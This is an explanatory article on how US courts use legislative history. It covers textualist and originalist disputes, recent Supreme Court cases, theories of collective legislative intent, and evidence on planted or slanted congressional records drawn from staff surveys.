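Textualists' refusal to use drafting records is harder to defend when they interpret the Constitution. Most textualist justices are also originalists, who hold that the Constitution keeps the meaning the public gave it when it was adopted, and they regularly consult debates from the time. *The Incompatibility of Textualist and Originalist Approaches to Legislative History*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the example of the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. To show that the Fourteenth Amendment was meant to be colour-blind, the majority quoted floor statements by several members of the Congress that proposed it, and Justice Thomas quoted more in a separate opinion. Textualists would give such remarks no authority in a case about an ordinary statute.

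One defence of treating the Constitution differently is that it is vaguer than most statutes, so judges need more help with it. The note replies that federal statutes also contain vague phrases, such as "decent, safe, and sanitary dwellings." Another defence is that the Constitution's framers had a special authority, but originalists also cite little-known legislators of the 1860s. The Reason commentary offers a third, that people debating ratification in 1788 were not trying to influence judges, whereas people who write committee reports may be. That is a sensible reason to trust the ratification debates more, but it cannot justify the different treatment, because Thomas's objection in *Digital Realty* was supposed to hold even for a report that everyone in the majority had read and believed.

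Scalia himself gave a better defence, which was that he used the framers' writings, like a dictionary, as evidence of how knowledgeable people of the time understood the words. The note objects that the justices often use them to establish what the framers were trying to achieve, which goes well beyond word usage. If informed readers are good evidence of public meaning, members of a committee that worked on a bill for months would seem to be good evidence too. The note suggests that textualists should accept at least the parts of legislative history that describe the problem a law was meant to solve.

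### The Supreme Court in 2025 and 2026

Jackson has made these points in several opinions. In 2025 she dissented in *Stanley v. City of Sanford*, where the Court held that a retired firefighter could not sue over her health benefits under a federal disability law. She later cited the decision as an example of the Court choosing what it considers the best reading without asking what Congress intended.

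The dispute reached a much larger audience in February 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency-powers statute, which lets the president "regulate" importation, does not let him impose tariffs. Four justices wrote about the statute's legislative history, and each used it differently, although Balls & Strikes complained that the main opinions on the winning side did not discuss it.

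Jackson, in a concurrence that no one else joined, treated the legislative history as decisive. She relied on House and Senate reports from 1941, when Congress first adopted the wording, and from 1977, when Congress reused it. The committees had described a power to freeze and control foreign-owned property, and a tariff does neither. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson, cited the 1977 reports in a footnote as further proof of a conclusion she had already reached from the text. Roberts said that a chain of inferences from "scant legislative history" could not support the president's reading. Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, cited the 1977 House report too, but "not for determining the meaning" of the statute. He used it only to show that members knew President Nixon had put a surcharge on imports in 1971 and that an appeals court had upheld the surcharge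 under the same wording in the earlier law.

Kavanaugh's distinction is narrower than it looks, since he also argued that members who knew about the surcharge would have understood the words to include tariffs. Jackson's evidence is also less clear than she suggests. The House committee described the power as one to "regulate or freeze" foreign property, which repeats the disputed verb. Its report also mentioned the Nixon surcharge, though Roberts noted that the committee had criticised presidents for stretching the old law. The Senate committee's phrase, "to control or freeze property transactions," supports her reading better.

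In March 2026, White argued in *Does legislative history have a judicial future?* that such disputes might become more common. For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine let judges defer to the agency that administered an ambiguous regulatory statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges now have to find the best reading of old and obscure statutes themselves, and lawyers will offer them committee reports to help. White notes that some leading textualists were never as strict as Scalia. Easterbrook, despite *Sinclair*, described his own criticisms as "cautions rather than bars to the use of legislative history." White nevertheless sides with Scalia, because he thinks the records almost never decide a case and tempt judges to be creative. But he warns textualists not to dismiss Jackson's claim that consulting the records restrains judges, since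 restraint was originally the textualists' own main argument.

The Saba decision came three months later. Five justices joined Barrett's majority opinion, including its rejection of what she called "old-time devotion" to legislative history, and only Sotomayor joined Jackson's defence of it. Kagan agreed with Jackson and Sotomayor that the Act allowed private suits, but she relied only on the text and statutory history. She would turn to legislative history only where a text remains "stubbornly ambiguous" after careful review, which is a form of conditional admission.

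The Regulatory Review's *Legislative History and Implied Causes of Action in Retreat* (2026) describes it as surprising that Barrett and Jackson both still analysed the reports in detail. Barrett argued that even if Congress's private intent counted, the reports did not support Jackson, because the passages on the disputed section never mentioned a right to sue. A lawyer who loses on the text can therefore still expect to argue about the reports, if only because the other side will. The National Law Review nonetheless advises lawyers to base their arguments on text, structure and statutory history in future cases about unstated rights to sue. Some older interpretations originally based on committee reports will survive anyway, because judges now follow them as precedent.

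## Whether a body of many members can have one intention

In *Holy Trinity*, Justice Brewer wrote about the intention of the legislature as if Congress were one person. Many legal scholars think that no such intention exists in most hard cases, though some of them still accept judges reading committee reports. A few people write a bill and several hundred legislators vote on it, and those legislators may have different things in mind, or nothing in particular. A court looking for intent therefore has to explain whose thoughts count and how it will combine them.

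### Radin's doubts

Max Radin, a law professor at Berkeley, made the classic sceptical argument in a 1930 article, which Manning quotes at length in *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015). Statutes use general words, which courts must apply to particular cases. Radin thought it almost impossible that several hundred legislators had all pictured the same cases when they voted for a general word, and even less likely that they had all thought about the case now in court and would all have decided it the same way.

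A court might conceivably learn everything in the mind of the drafter, or of a committee of six that approved every word. But if the legislature accepted the draft without debate, the court would still not know what the other four or five hundred members had in mind. They only acquiesced, and people do that for many reasons. One senator might have voted for the contract labour law to please the glassworkers, another because he disliked foreigners, and another in return for help with a canal.

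Scholars who disagree about much else share these doubts. Scalia wrote that there was no legislative intent on "99.99 percent" of the questions of interpretation that reach the courts. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, whose 1958 teaching materials shaped modern purposivism, thought it overwhelmingly probable that in a hard case the legislature "gave no particular thought to the matter." They knew that purposivism's reasonable legislator did not describe Congress, and offered it as a rule for judges.

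The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a judge who knew what everyone involved in a law was thinking would still have to decide whose views to count. The candidates include the members who voted against it, the aides who drafted it and the president who signed it. The judge would then have to combine those views, perhaps by looking for one that a majority shared, or by taking the view of the largest group or of an imaginary average member. These methods can give different answers, and knowing what each person thought does not settle which method to use.

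### Three legislators and a clergyman

A small example shows how combining legislators' views can go wrong. Suppose three legislators, A, B and C, pass a law against hiring foreigners to perform "labor," and nobody mentions the clergy. The law covers a hired clergyman only if preaching is labor and the law should reach professionals as well as manual workers. A accepts both conditions. B agrees that preaching is labor but wants the law to cover only manual workers. C wants it to cover professionals but doesn't regard preaching as labor. Each condition has majority support, yet two of the three legislators would not apply the law to the clergyman.

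| | Preaching is labor (X) | The law should reach professionals (Y) | The law covers hired clergy (X and Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

All three legislators are consistent and honest. Suppose a clerk accurately reports that most members believe preaching is labor and that most believe the law should reach professionals. A judge who combined the two statements would fine the church. Yet if the legislators had voted on covering the clergy, they would have rejected it two to one.

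Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A judge could try to avoid it by ignoring the reasons and asking only how the three would have voted on clergymen. That settles the church's case but doesn't help with the next one, because B and C would both leave out the clergyman for unrelated reasons and might well disagree about a schoolteacher. The example proves only that a majority's reasons can conflict with its decision, not how often they do. The conflict doesn't arise when the members of the majority share the same reasons.

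Majority voting can also produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose three legislators are choosing between a limit on a reader's total time with a library book, a limit on each loan, and no limit. The first legislator prefers them in that order. The second prefers a limit on each loan, then no limit, then a limit on total time. The third wants no limit, but prefers a limit on total time to a limit on each loan, which readers could evade by borrowing the book again. A limit on total time then beats a limit on each loan by two votes to one, a limit on each loan beats no limit, and no limit beats a limit on total time. If the chamber votes on two of the options and then sets the winner against the third, the option it held back will win.

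The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always avoid such inconsistencies while meeting a few modest conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo, in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, describe the theorem's introduction to legal scholarship as "quite a bombshell." Easterbrook used it in 1983 to argue that a majority's choice may depend on the order of the votes or when debate stopped. He concluded that judges who predict how a legislature would have decided a question it never decided are making "little more than wild guesses." The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle went furthest, calling legislative intent an oxymoron in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It.'" In his view, each member has intentions, but they do not add up to an intention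 of Congress.

McNollgast (the joint name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast) replied in *Legislative Intent* (1994) that a vote can be unstable and still have meaning. Union members may approve a pay agreement when most would have preferred another deal that nobody put to them, and people still know what the agreement requires. McNollgast added that committees and rules of debate keep Congress's choices fairly stable, citing Shepsle's own 1979 work. This is a good answer to the claim that a statute has no collective meaning, but a weaker one to Easterbrook's narrower claim, because a judge who wants to know how Congress would have settled an open question still has to work out who controlled the agenda.

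### Landis and the missing ashtrays

James Landis, a Harvard law professor who later helped draft federal securities laws, replied to Radin in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that "intent" can mean either the meaning legislators expected their words to have or the purpose they hoped to achieve. Landis thought legislatures commonly, though not always, had an intent in the first sense, and that when they did, the records showed it clearly.

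The philosopher Gerald MacCallum examined this dispute in detail in *Legislative Intent* (1966) and showed why Landis's two senses need separating. A legislator may know exactly how people will understand a clause but be wrong about what will happen when they obey it. A judge who then stretches the words to make the law succeed may serve the legislator's purpose by giving the clause a meaning the legislator never expected.

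Mac Callum also pointed out that the sceptics' talk of mental pictures is mistaken, because people can intend a general word to cover things they have never pictured. In his example, a man needs ashtrays for a meeting in a building he has never visited, and he asks his assistant to bring all the ashtrays in the building. The assistant brings none, explaining that his employer could not have been thinking of any of the ones he found. That reasoning is plainly silly. But the assistant also should not tear built-in ashtrays off the walls, because his employer would have excluded those if he had thought of them.

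So legislators do not need to have imagined the same cases to agree about them, and Radin's most quotable point is weaker than it looks. This does not answer his point about silent members. MacCallum also concedes that the assistant can guess the exceptions only because he knows his employer, whereas a judge may be remote from the legislators in time and background. Even the employer might not know what he had intended for an object only roughly like an ashtray, and hard cases in court are often of that kind.

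MacCallum found that nearly all the sceptics would accept that a legislature had an intention if every member of the voting majority shared it. They denied only that this often happened, or that anyone could find out whether it had. But judges who appeal to legislative intent make no serious attempt to discover what the whole majority thought. They act more as if the committee were the legislature's agent. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1935 that members take a position on a law's general purposes and "accept the work of the committees" on the details.

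The comparison with agency is imperfect because an ordinary agent can bind the person who appointed him, while a committee's draft has no legal effect until the legislature passes it. Legislatures also have almost no rules for determining when they have intended something, although their rules for enactment are precise.

### Agreeing to a plan, or to an explanation

In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), the Oxford law professor Richard Ekins defends the idea that a legislature can have an intention. Manning calls the book the fullest theoretical defence in many years. Ekins agrees with the sceptics that combining individual intentions is "not sound," but he argues that a group can still act jointly if its members adopt a procedure for choosing a plan and then treat the chosen plan as theirs. Members of an orchestra may dislike the programme for different reasons and still play it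 together. In a legislature, the bill sets out the plan, and Ekins argues that an interpreter should use public evidence to read it as the reasoned choice of a single lawmaker.

On this view, the private reasons of A, B and C no longer matter. They have jointly adopted a plan about hired labour, and the judge should ask what that plan, sensibly understood, requires for clergymen. But this requires the judge to assume that there is a coherent plan. Ekins recommends that assumption even though he admits that Congress has trouble legislating well because so many people can block a bill or demand changes to it. Manning objects that Ekins never explains why anyone should assume this of a legislature so far from his ideal.

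Another reply to the sceptics is that members adopt a text together with its official explanation. If a committee circulates a report saying the law does not apply to the clergy, and A, B and C then vote for the bill without objecting, a court can hold them to the report whatever they privately believed. People who sign a contract after reading an agreed summary of it are in a similar position. Judge Richard Posner had something like this in mind in 1994, when he called the slogan that Congress votes on the bill and not on the report "pretty empty," at least for technical laws that members could hardly follow without the report.

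The view has the advantage of relying on public acts. Its weakness is that it treats silence as agreement, although most members cannot amend the report. Mac Callum gives the best reason for accepting such a rule anyway. Once courts regularly read reports, legislators know this, and a member who leaves a report unchallenged has some idea of the consequences. The argument depends on courts behaving predictably, and he thought they were not yet predictable enough.

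### Whose words to believe

McNollgast start from the sceptics' description of Congress, in which members disagree and often mislead each other. They treat a statute as a bargain, rather like a contract, and try to identify who had to agree to it and which of those people a judge can believe.

McNollgast call a member pivotal if his action at some stage can decide the bill's fate. Swing voters are pivotal, and so is anyone who controls a "veto gate," such as a subcommittee chair who can refuse to take the bill up. Colleagues can overrule the chair, but that takes time and favours, and the more of these they would need, the more they will concede to the chair. The president is usually pivotal too, because of the veto. Members who opposed the bill in the key votes were outside the bargain even if they voted for it at the end, and McNollgast would give their account of it no weight. Their defeated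 amendments may still help to show the bargain's limits.

A judge then has to separate informative statements from what economists call cheap talk. An outsider can learn something from a statement or action if it required the speaker to give something up, or if somebody can punish the speaker for lying. A committee that sends a bill to the floor has spent effort that could have gone to other bills, and its members risk penalties if their report misleads the chamber. A senator who inserts a speech in the Record to please a lobby group risks very little, and would have done the same whatever the bill meant.

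McNollgast describe a judge choosing among four readings of a clause. After studying the text, the judge gives Reading 1 a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. Choosing Reading 1 is sensible, but it will be wrong 60% of the time. Extending their example shows the value of a good signal. Suppose a member announces that Reading 2 is correct. If he would have said so whatever the bargain was, the probabilities do not change. Now suppose the speaker is a floor manager who needs her colleagues' trust. She would endorse Reading 2 with a probability of 0.8 if it was the bargain and 0.1 if it was not. The overall probability that she endorses it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Since 0.16 of that comes from the case in which she is right, her endorsement raises the probability of Reading 2 from 0.2 to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or two-thirds.

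In practice nobody can measure how likely a senator is to lie, so the numbers only illustrate the reasoning. *The Positive Political Theory of Legislative History* (Rodriguez and Weingast, 2003) applies that reasoning to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Southern senators were filibustering the bill, and its supporters needed 67 votes to end debate. The Senate had 67 Democrats, but 20 were Southerners who opposed the bill, which left 47. The supporters therefore needed at least 20 of the 33 Republicans, fewer than 20 of whom were liberal or moderate. This made conservative Republicans pivotal, and the bill passed because changes to it won them over.

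According to Rodriguez and Weingast, this explains why the records of major laws are so contradictory. A bill's ardent supporters describe it broadly, partly to influence courts, while members who joined late emphasize the concessions they won. Judges often turn to the bill's drafters, who are usually ardent supporters with a reason to play down those concessions.

The ban on employment discrimination at issue in *Weber* was part of this Act, and Brennan's evidence of Congress's aim included a speech by Hubert Humphrey, a leading supporter of the bill. On this theory, the speech is better evidence of what Humphrey wanted than of what he had to give up. Brennan had stronger evidence in a clause that senators added during the negotiations. It provides that nothing in the ban shall "require" employers to give preferential treatment, and he pointed out that Congress could have written "require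 or permit."

The theory fits poorly with the usual ranking of sources, which places a sponsor's remarks well above those of ordinary members. The reluctant members also have a reason to exaggerate, since they want credit for moderating the bill. The most believable statement is probably one against the speaker's interest, as when a champion of the bill admits on the floor that it will not do something he wanted.

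McNollgast's method does not simply favour one political side. They examined two rulings that environmentalists had welcomed. In 1971 a federal appeals court applied a new environmental policy law to the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1972 a trial judge read the Clean Air Act as protecting areas where the air was still clean. McNollgast concluded that the 1971 ruling rested on what pivotal members had done, and the 1972 ruling mainly on cheap talk.

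They also concede that there may be no bargain to find, because a coalition that cannot agree sometimes passes a vague law on purpose and lets an agency or a court take the blame for the result. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, saw "provocative possibilities" in the approach but raised unresolved issues.

### What better facts cannot settle

Researchers have since asked the people who draft federal bills how they work, most extensively in a survey of congressional staff by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman. Manning replies that such research, however good, cannot establish whose intention should count in court. Policy aides may record a deal in a list of bullet points and later explain it in a committee report, while a separate office of nonpartisan drafters turns it into formal text. Even if the bullet points were the most faithful record of what the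 negotiators wanted, a court would still need a reason to treat those wishes as the decision of Congress, which neither voted on the bullet points nor published them.

Manning compares this with the drafting of the Constitution. If historians discovered that the committee that wrote the final draft had used words in its own peculiar way, few people would think this changed the Constitution's meaning, unless its ratifiers had understood the words the same way. He also asks why Congress, if it wants its reports to count, does not attach them to its bills as an appendix and vote on both.

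Manning is right that facts about drafting do not settle which of these documents should count. But his preference for the text Congress voted on is also a judgment about what ought to count, as he says himself. Someone who thinks members should answer for the explanations they accepted could point out that Congress's procedures include circulating reports. Facts would then matter a good deal, because a court applying that principle would need to know whether members had relied on the report or never seen it.

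The argument also weakens a claim textualists have sometimes made in defense of their method, that the enacted words best capture the compromise legislators struck. Manning admits that he had implied this. He now defends the method on the ground that the text is what Congress chose to put to a vote. Gluck and Bressman also accept that a single congressional intent is a fiction.

A judge can accept all of this and still read committee reports. Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, doubts as much as Manning does that Congress has an actual intention on hard questions. He still thinks judges should consult legislative history, because a judge filling a gap shows more respect for the legislature by studying how its members analysed the problem than by relying on personal judgment alone. Manning disagrees with him about the reports. Strauss's argument requires the records to be an honest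 account of how members saw the problem, even if Congress had no single intention.

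## How records can be planted or skewed, and what is known about it

A judge who reads committee reports to see how legislators understood a problem can go wrong in three ways. Someone may have put a statement in the record to influence courts. An honest author may have described a view that most members did not share. Or the explanation the judge needs may never have reached the record. A judge can guard against a planted speech by finding out when it entered the record, but cannot recover a discussion that nobody wrote down.

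### Statements written for judges

In *Blanchard v. Bergeron* (1989), the Supreme Court considered whether a civil rights plaintiff's fee agreement with his lawyer limited the fees the losing side had to pay. The majority relied partly on a Senate committee report, which cited several lower-court decisions as good examples of how to set fees. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but objected to this use of the report. He was sure few members of Congress had read it and very few of those had looked up the decisions. He assumed a staff member had added the citations, perhaps at a lobbyist's suggestion, to influence later courts, and he described the "heady feeling" a young staffer must get from turning obscure decisions into national law.

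Scalia argued from his general knowledge of how committees work and had no evidence of who had chosen these citations or why. Citing a decision is also a quick way for a committee to show what it means.

There is much better evidence for an insertion that the Supreme Court considered in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). Salim Hamdan, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, was challenging the military commission set to try him. While his case was before the Court, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which barred courts from hearing Guantánamo prisoners' habeas petitions, the traditional way to challenge a detention. Congress specified that two related paragraphs applied to pending cases but did not say whether the ban did. If it did, the Court could not hear Hamdan's case.

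The Congressional Record for 21 December 2005, the day the Senate finished work on the bill, contains a long conversation between two of the bill's sponsors, Lindsey Graham and Jon Kyl, that never took place. In it they agree that the new law will end the existing cases, and Kyl remarks that he can see Graham on the floor, as if the debate were live. SCOTUSblog's *Hamdan and a few minutes in the Senate* reports that the senators completed the bill within minutes and spent most of that time congratulating one another. A recording of that part of the session contains no debate, yet the Record of it runs to 21 pages, eight of them taken up by Graham and Kyl. Senate officials confirmed to Slate that the exchange was inserted. A senator who wants to add a statement signs it and writes "live" on it, and the other senators routinely consent.

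The Justice Department cited the conversation when it asked the Court to dismiss Hamdan's case. Graham and Kyl also cited it in their own brief, arguing that readers should presume the Record reflects live debate unless a bullet marks the statement. Hamdan's lawyers pointed to the recording.

The Court kept the case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the text and on the Senate's removal of earlier wording that would have covered pending cases. In a footnote, he gave no weight to the conversation, which the briefs had cited, because the senators appeared to have inserted it after the debate. He noted that Kyl had called the bill "now-completed."

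Stevens was less strict with the other side. A third sponsor, Carl Levin, had argued on the floor in November that the law would spare pending cases, while urging the Senate to adopt the wording it eventually enacted. That is fairly strong evidence. But Stevens also cited a statement by Levin from the same pages of 21 December, and according to SCOTUSblog nobody had spoken those words either. Scalia, dissenting, thought both sides had written their statements for use in this lawsuit. He also mocked the idea that it matters whether a senator speaks to an empty chamber or hands in a text. It does matter somewhat, because opponents can answer a speech made before the vote.

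Congress had already tried to prevent a contest of this kind in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Part of that Act covers when an employer can defend, as a "business necessity," employment practices that exclude more members of one racial group than another. Legislators had reached a difficult compromise, and each side had reason to describe it in its own favour. Section 105(b) therefore names a single memorandum in the Congressional Record and forbids courts to use any other statement as legislative history on these questions.

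Both chambers voted for the section that names the memorandum, which answers much of the complaint that nobody enacted the record. Naming it in the statute also comes close to Manning's suggestion that Congress should attach its explanations to its bills. But the memorandum is only a few sentences long. It explains "business necessity" by referring to the Supreme Court's decisions before a 1989 ruling that Congress wanted to undo, and those decisions had not described the standard consistently. The memorandum therefore left the hardest question open, although agreeing on it had kept rival explanations out of court.

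### Authors who may not speak for the majority

On 19 July 1982, during a Senate debate on a tax bill, William Armstrong of Colorado asked Robert Dole, the chairman of the Finance Committee, whether he wanted courts to take guidance from the committee's report. Dole said he certainly hoped so. Under further questioning, he admitted that he had not written the report or finished reading it, and that he would have to check whether any senator had written it. The committee had not voted on it. Armstrong then pointed out that senators had no way to change the report, even if a majority of them disagreed with something in it.

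Scalia, then an appeals judge, reprinted this exchange in his concurring opinion in *Mary Jane Ruderman Hirschey v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985), and it has become a standard example in arguments against relying on committee reports. It clearly shows how little control senators have over a report. It is weaker evidence that the report misrepresented them, because Dole also said he had been there while the staff wrote it and had worked carefully with them. Armstrong addressed his conclusion to "any jurist" who might come across it, so his warning against legislative history is itself a floor statement written for judges.

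The House committee report at issue in *Hirschey* had a more specific defect, because it explained wording that an earlier Congress had drafted. The case concerned a law that lets people who win against the government recover their legal fees. Appeals courts disagreed about one of its provisions. In 1985 Congress re-enacted the provision unchanged, and the committee wrote in its report that this ratified the reading of four of those courts. Scalia thought it absurd that Congress would settle a dispute about some words by passing the same words again, especially when it had bothered to change an "and" to an "or" in the same section. When a committee explains its own wording, he wrote, one can at least suppose that someone chose the words to carry that meaning. He suggested giving this committee's view of an earlier Congress's wording the weight of "an equivalently unreasoned law review article."

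In *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Allapattah Services, Inc.* (2005), by contrast, the report came from people who knew the statute's text well. When citizens of different states sue each other under state law, a federal court can hear the case only if the amount in dispute exceeds a minimum, now $75,000. In *Zahn v. International Paper Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court had held that every member of a class action had to meet this requirement separately. Congress passed a statute in 1990 to overturn a different decision, but its wording seemed to overturn *Zahn* as well. The House committee wrote in its report that it did not intend that result.

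Three law professors who had helped draft the provision later discussed it in an article. The Supreme Court majority read this as an admission that the text overruled *Zahn* and that the passage in the report was an attempt to undo this. The Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zahn* no longer applied, and the majority refused to credit what it called a "deliberate effort to amend a statute through a committee report." Stevens, dissenting, thought the professors meant only that people might read the text too broadly, so a clarification was sensible. He called the report a "virtual billboard of congressional intent" and saw no sign of a conspiracy among professors, staff and lobbyists.

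On either account, the drafters knew that the wording was broad and addressed the problem in the report instead of the bill, much as the Senate committee in *Holy Trinity* had done. That was risky, but it does not show that they deceived anyone. The House committee had described the proposals it was adopting as "modest" and "noncontroversial," and the majority itself had little sense of whether any member would have minded the loss of *Zahn*. Most members probably had no view on the question. If so, the committee neither contradicted nor reported the opinion of most of Congress.

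### Explanations that never reached the record

Judge Patricia Wald complained in 1983 that Congress transcribed hearings and debates for courts to use, but not some of the most important decision-making, such as committee markups and conference negotiations. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) found only seven citations to a markup in the Supreme Court's history. A quarter of the congressional staff they interviewed mentioned markups, unprompted, as an important stage. One said markup was where members talked about "the meaning of particular words."

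The record may also be getting thinner. Party leaders now often assemble major bills themselves, outside the committees that would once have produced reports on them. They may combine many bills into one omnibus bill shortly before the vote. Cross and Gluck, in *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (2020), list "less legislative history" among the effects of these methods. They interviewed more than twenty people in Congress's nonpartisan offices between 2017 and 2019, and another twenty who worked for members or committees. They concluded that expert work on legislation has continued, but earlier in the process and further from public view. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates what a bill will cost, and legislators sometimes care more about this estimate than about the bill's exact words.

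A gap in the record can mislead a judge even if every surviving document is honest. Suppose party leaders settle a clause in a private meeting, and the only public explanation is a speech by a senator who was not there. The judge may rely on the speech because the record contains nothing to compare it with.

### What congressional drafters told researchers

Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staff over five months in 2011 and 2012. Most were committee lawyers. Of the 137, 54 worked for Democrats, 52 worked for Republicans, and 28 were nonpartisan drafters from the Offices of Legislative Counsel. The researchers asked everyone the same 171 questions, 37 of them about legislative history, and collected more than 4,000 comments.

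The answers partly support the critics. More than 90% of respondents said that drafters use legislative history to influence how courts read ambiguous or contested terms. But a committee can write for judges without deceiving them. About 94% also said they use these records to shape how government agencies apply the law. Bressman and Gluck, in the second part of the study (2014), describe agencies as the staff's main partners in discussing what a law means. The legal scholar James Brudney has argued that having several audiences makes the record more reliable, because at least some of it serves a working purpose unrelated to lawsuits.

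Some uses of legislative history do not encourage candour. About 92% of respondents said that it helps to close political deals. One explained that a colloquy, a scripted conversation on the floor, can win over a hesitant member by assuring him that the bill means what he wants, and added that "people will say anything at that point."

The researchers also asked how reliable each kind of record is.

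| Record | Very reliable | Somewhat reliable | Not reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reports | 71% | 22% | 4% |
| Committee reports supporting the bill | 69% | 28% | 2% |
| Committee reports opposing the bill | 29% | 48% | 19% |
| Hearing transcripts | 20% | 50% | 27% |
| Floor statements supporting the bill | 14% | 61% | 24% |
| Floor statements by party leaders | 12% | 53% | 34% |
| Floor statements opposing the bill | 7% | 45% | 47% |

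Staff and courts agree about the top of this list, but lower down, staff drew distinctions that courts usually miss. They trusted a colloquy between a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party, because both sides had agreed on the script. They distrusted colloquies that involved only one side or that a member had inserted into the record without notice, and some named the Graham–Kyl conversation as an example.

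They were also more tolerant of late explanations. About 65% thought legislative history was most reliable close to the bill's passage, and 40% included a period just after the vote. They said the experts who understand a bill best are often too busy finishing it to write the explanation before the vote. "A really long delay is fishy," one added. Courts that ignore everything written after the vote probably miss some honest explanations, but a judge cannot easily tell these apart from the kind that Graham and Kyl supplied.

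The staff were more cautious about legislative history in omnibus bills. About half said it plays a different role there, typically because there is less of it and because material from several committees is jumbled together. In spending bills, the committee's report specifies where the money goes, and one respondent described the bill itself as "just a bunch of numbers." The Supreme Court nevertheless gives these reports especially little weight. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Court disregarded committee reports saying that a dam should go ahead despite the Endangered Species Act, because the instruction was not in the bills. Gluck and Bressman think the Court's rule doesn't match how Congress works, though they allow that Congress may not want courts to enforce such reports strictly.

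The survey weakens Scalia's complaint about the young staffer in *Blanchard*, because unelected staff also write nearly all of the statute. Much of the statutory text comes from Legislative Counsel, while the people who write the reports usually work directly for members and can lose their jobs for misrepresenting them. Members may also know the explanation of a bill better than its text, since the Senate Finance Committee and the House Budget Committee vote on a plain-language description and never on the statutory text. These findings don't answer Armstrong's objection, though, because senators still cannot amend a report.

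The respondents were volunteers, about a fifth of the roughly 650 lawyers in Congress's committees and drafting offices, and may have cared more about the subject than their colleagues did. Four-fifths of them wrote legislative history as part of their job, so when 92% said it was useful to courts, they were partly praising their own work. But 79% of the Legislative Counsel lawyers, who mostly don't write it, agreed. The survey is good evidence of what drafters trust, but it did not compare any report or speech with the deal it was supposed to describe.

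### Who writes each kind of record

Cross (2020), in *Legislative History in the Modern Congress*, asks who writes these documents, a question that the debate over reliability had largely skipped. He compares judges who talk vaguely about "staffers" to someone who investigates a patient's treatment without asking whether a cardiologist, a nurse or the hospital's press officer wrote each page of the file.

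Cross interviewed thirty congressional staff and found a fairly regular division of labour. Policy staff on the committees write the committee reports and most of what the chair and the senior opposition member say about the committee's subjects. Policy staff in members' own offices write the other statements for hearings and markups. A member's communications staff often write the other floor statements. Their job is to get the member re-elected, and they tend to know much less about the bill.

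Cross therefore proposes a new order of reliability. Committee reports stay at the top, followed by statements from the committee's chair and senior opposition member, then other statements at markups and hearings, and finally other floor statements. The biggest change is that a bill's sponsor loses the privileged place courts have traditionally given sponsors. The new order fits what Gluck and Bressman heard about the importance of committees. Their figures give less support to ranking hearings above floor speeches, because more respondents called hearing transcripts "very reliable" than said so of floor speeches, but slightly more also called them "not reliable."

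An author's job is a reasonable guide to what the author knows and wants to achieve, but a poorer guide to whether a particular sentence is true. The staff who understand a bill best are also best able to slant its explanation unnoticed. If the *Allapattah* majority was right about the House report, Cross's ranking would have led a judge to the misleading passage.

### Whether anyone catches a false explanation

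Defenders of legislative history, including McNollgast, reply that legislators can punish colleagues who give misleading explanations. Gluck and Bressman found some support for this. Seventeen of their respondents said they judged a document partly by its author's experience or reputation, and one remarked that some members were "notorious for inserting sneaky comments." Members also object when they suspect tampering. In June 1983 the House voted 409–0 on the matter that led to an inquiry into alleged improper alterations of House documents, the House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct's *Investigation Pursuant to House Resolution 254* (1983).

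This kind of discipline protects members better than courts, because colleagues know whose insertions to ignore and a judge reading the same page thirty years later probably doesn't. It also works only if someone notices the statement, and other members have little reason to look for a speech that a senator adds after the vote.

The other reply is that courts can learn to sort good records from bad. Gluck and Bressman suggest fairly easy improvements, such as reading markups and giving more weight to documents that leaders of both parties issue together. Lawyers help too, since each side has a reason to expose the other's weak evidence. This scrutiny worked in *Hamdan*, where the recording settled whether the conversation had taken place. But in *Allapattah* the judges had the professors' own article and still could not agree whether the report was a trick.

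Nobody knows how often planting succeeds. To count a success, a researcher would have to show that a statement misdescribed what legislators had agreed, that a judge relied on it, and that the judge would otherwise have decided differently. Neither the survey nor the interview studies attempted this, and more interviews would not help much, because people who plant statements have little reason to admit it. The known cases are also a poor sample. Hamdan's lawyers had a recording and a strong reason to check it, whereas a successful insertion in the record of a statute that drew little attention would look like any other page. In his *Hamdan* dissent, Scalia called such insertions a "now-common tactic," while some staff told Gluck and Bressman that they were not worried about sneaky colleagues, but neither view was based on a count.

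## Whether drafting records constrain judges or give them more to choose from

A judge can misuse even an honest record by quoting only the parts that support a result chosen in advance. Harold Leventhal, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington in the 1970s, made the best-known remark about this. His colleague Patricia Wald reported in 1983 that he had compared citing legislative history to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends." In a 1993 opinion, Scalia repeated a version set at a cocktail party. A FindLaw column on that opinion explains the worry that anyone who searches the Congressional Record on a reasonably complicated bill can find support for several positions.

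In *Weber*, a common example, Brennan found support in the record for letting employers run training schemes for black workers, but Justice William Rehnquist spent more than twenty-five pages of his dissent arguing from the same record that the chief sponsors had clearly said the bill forbade all such schemes.

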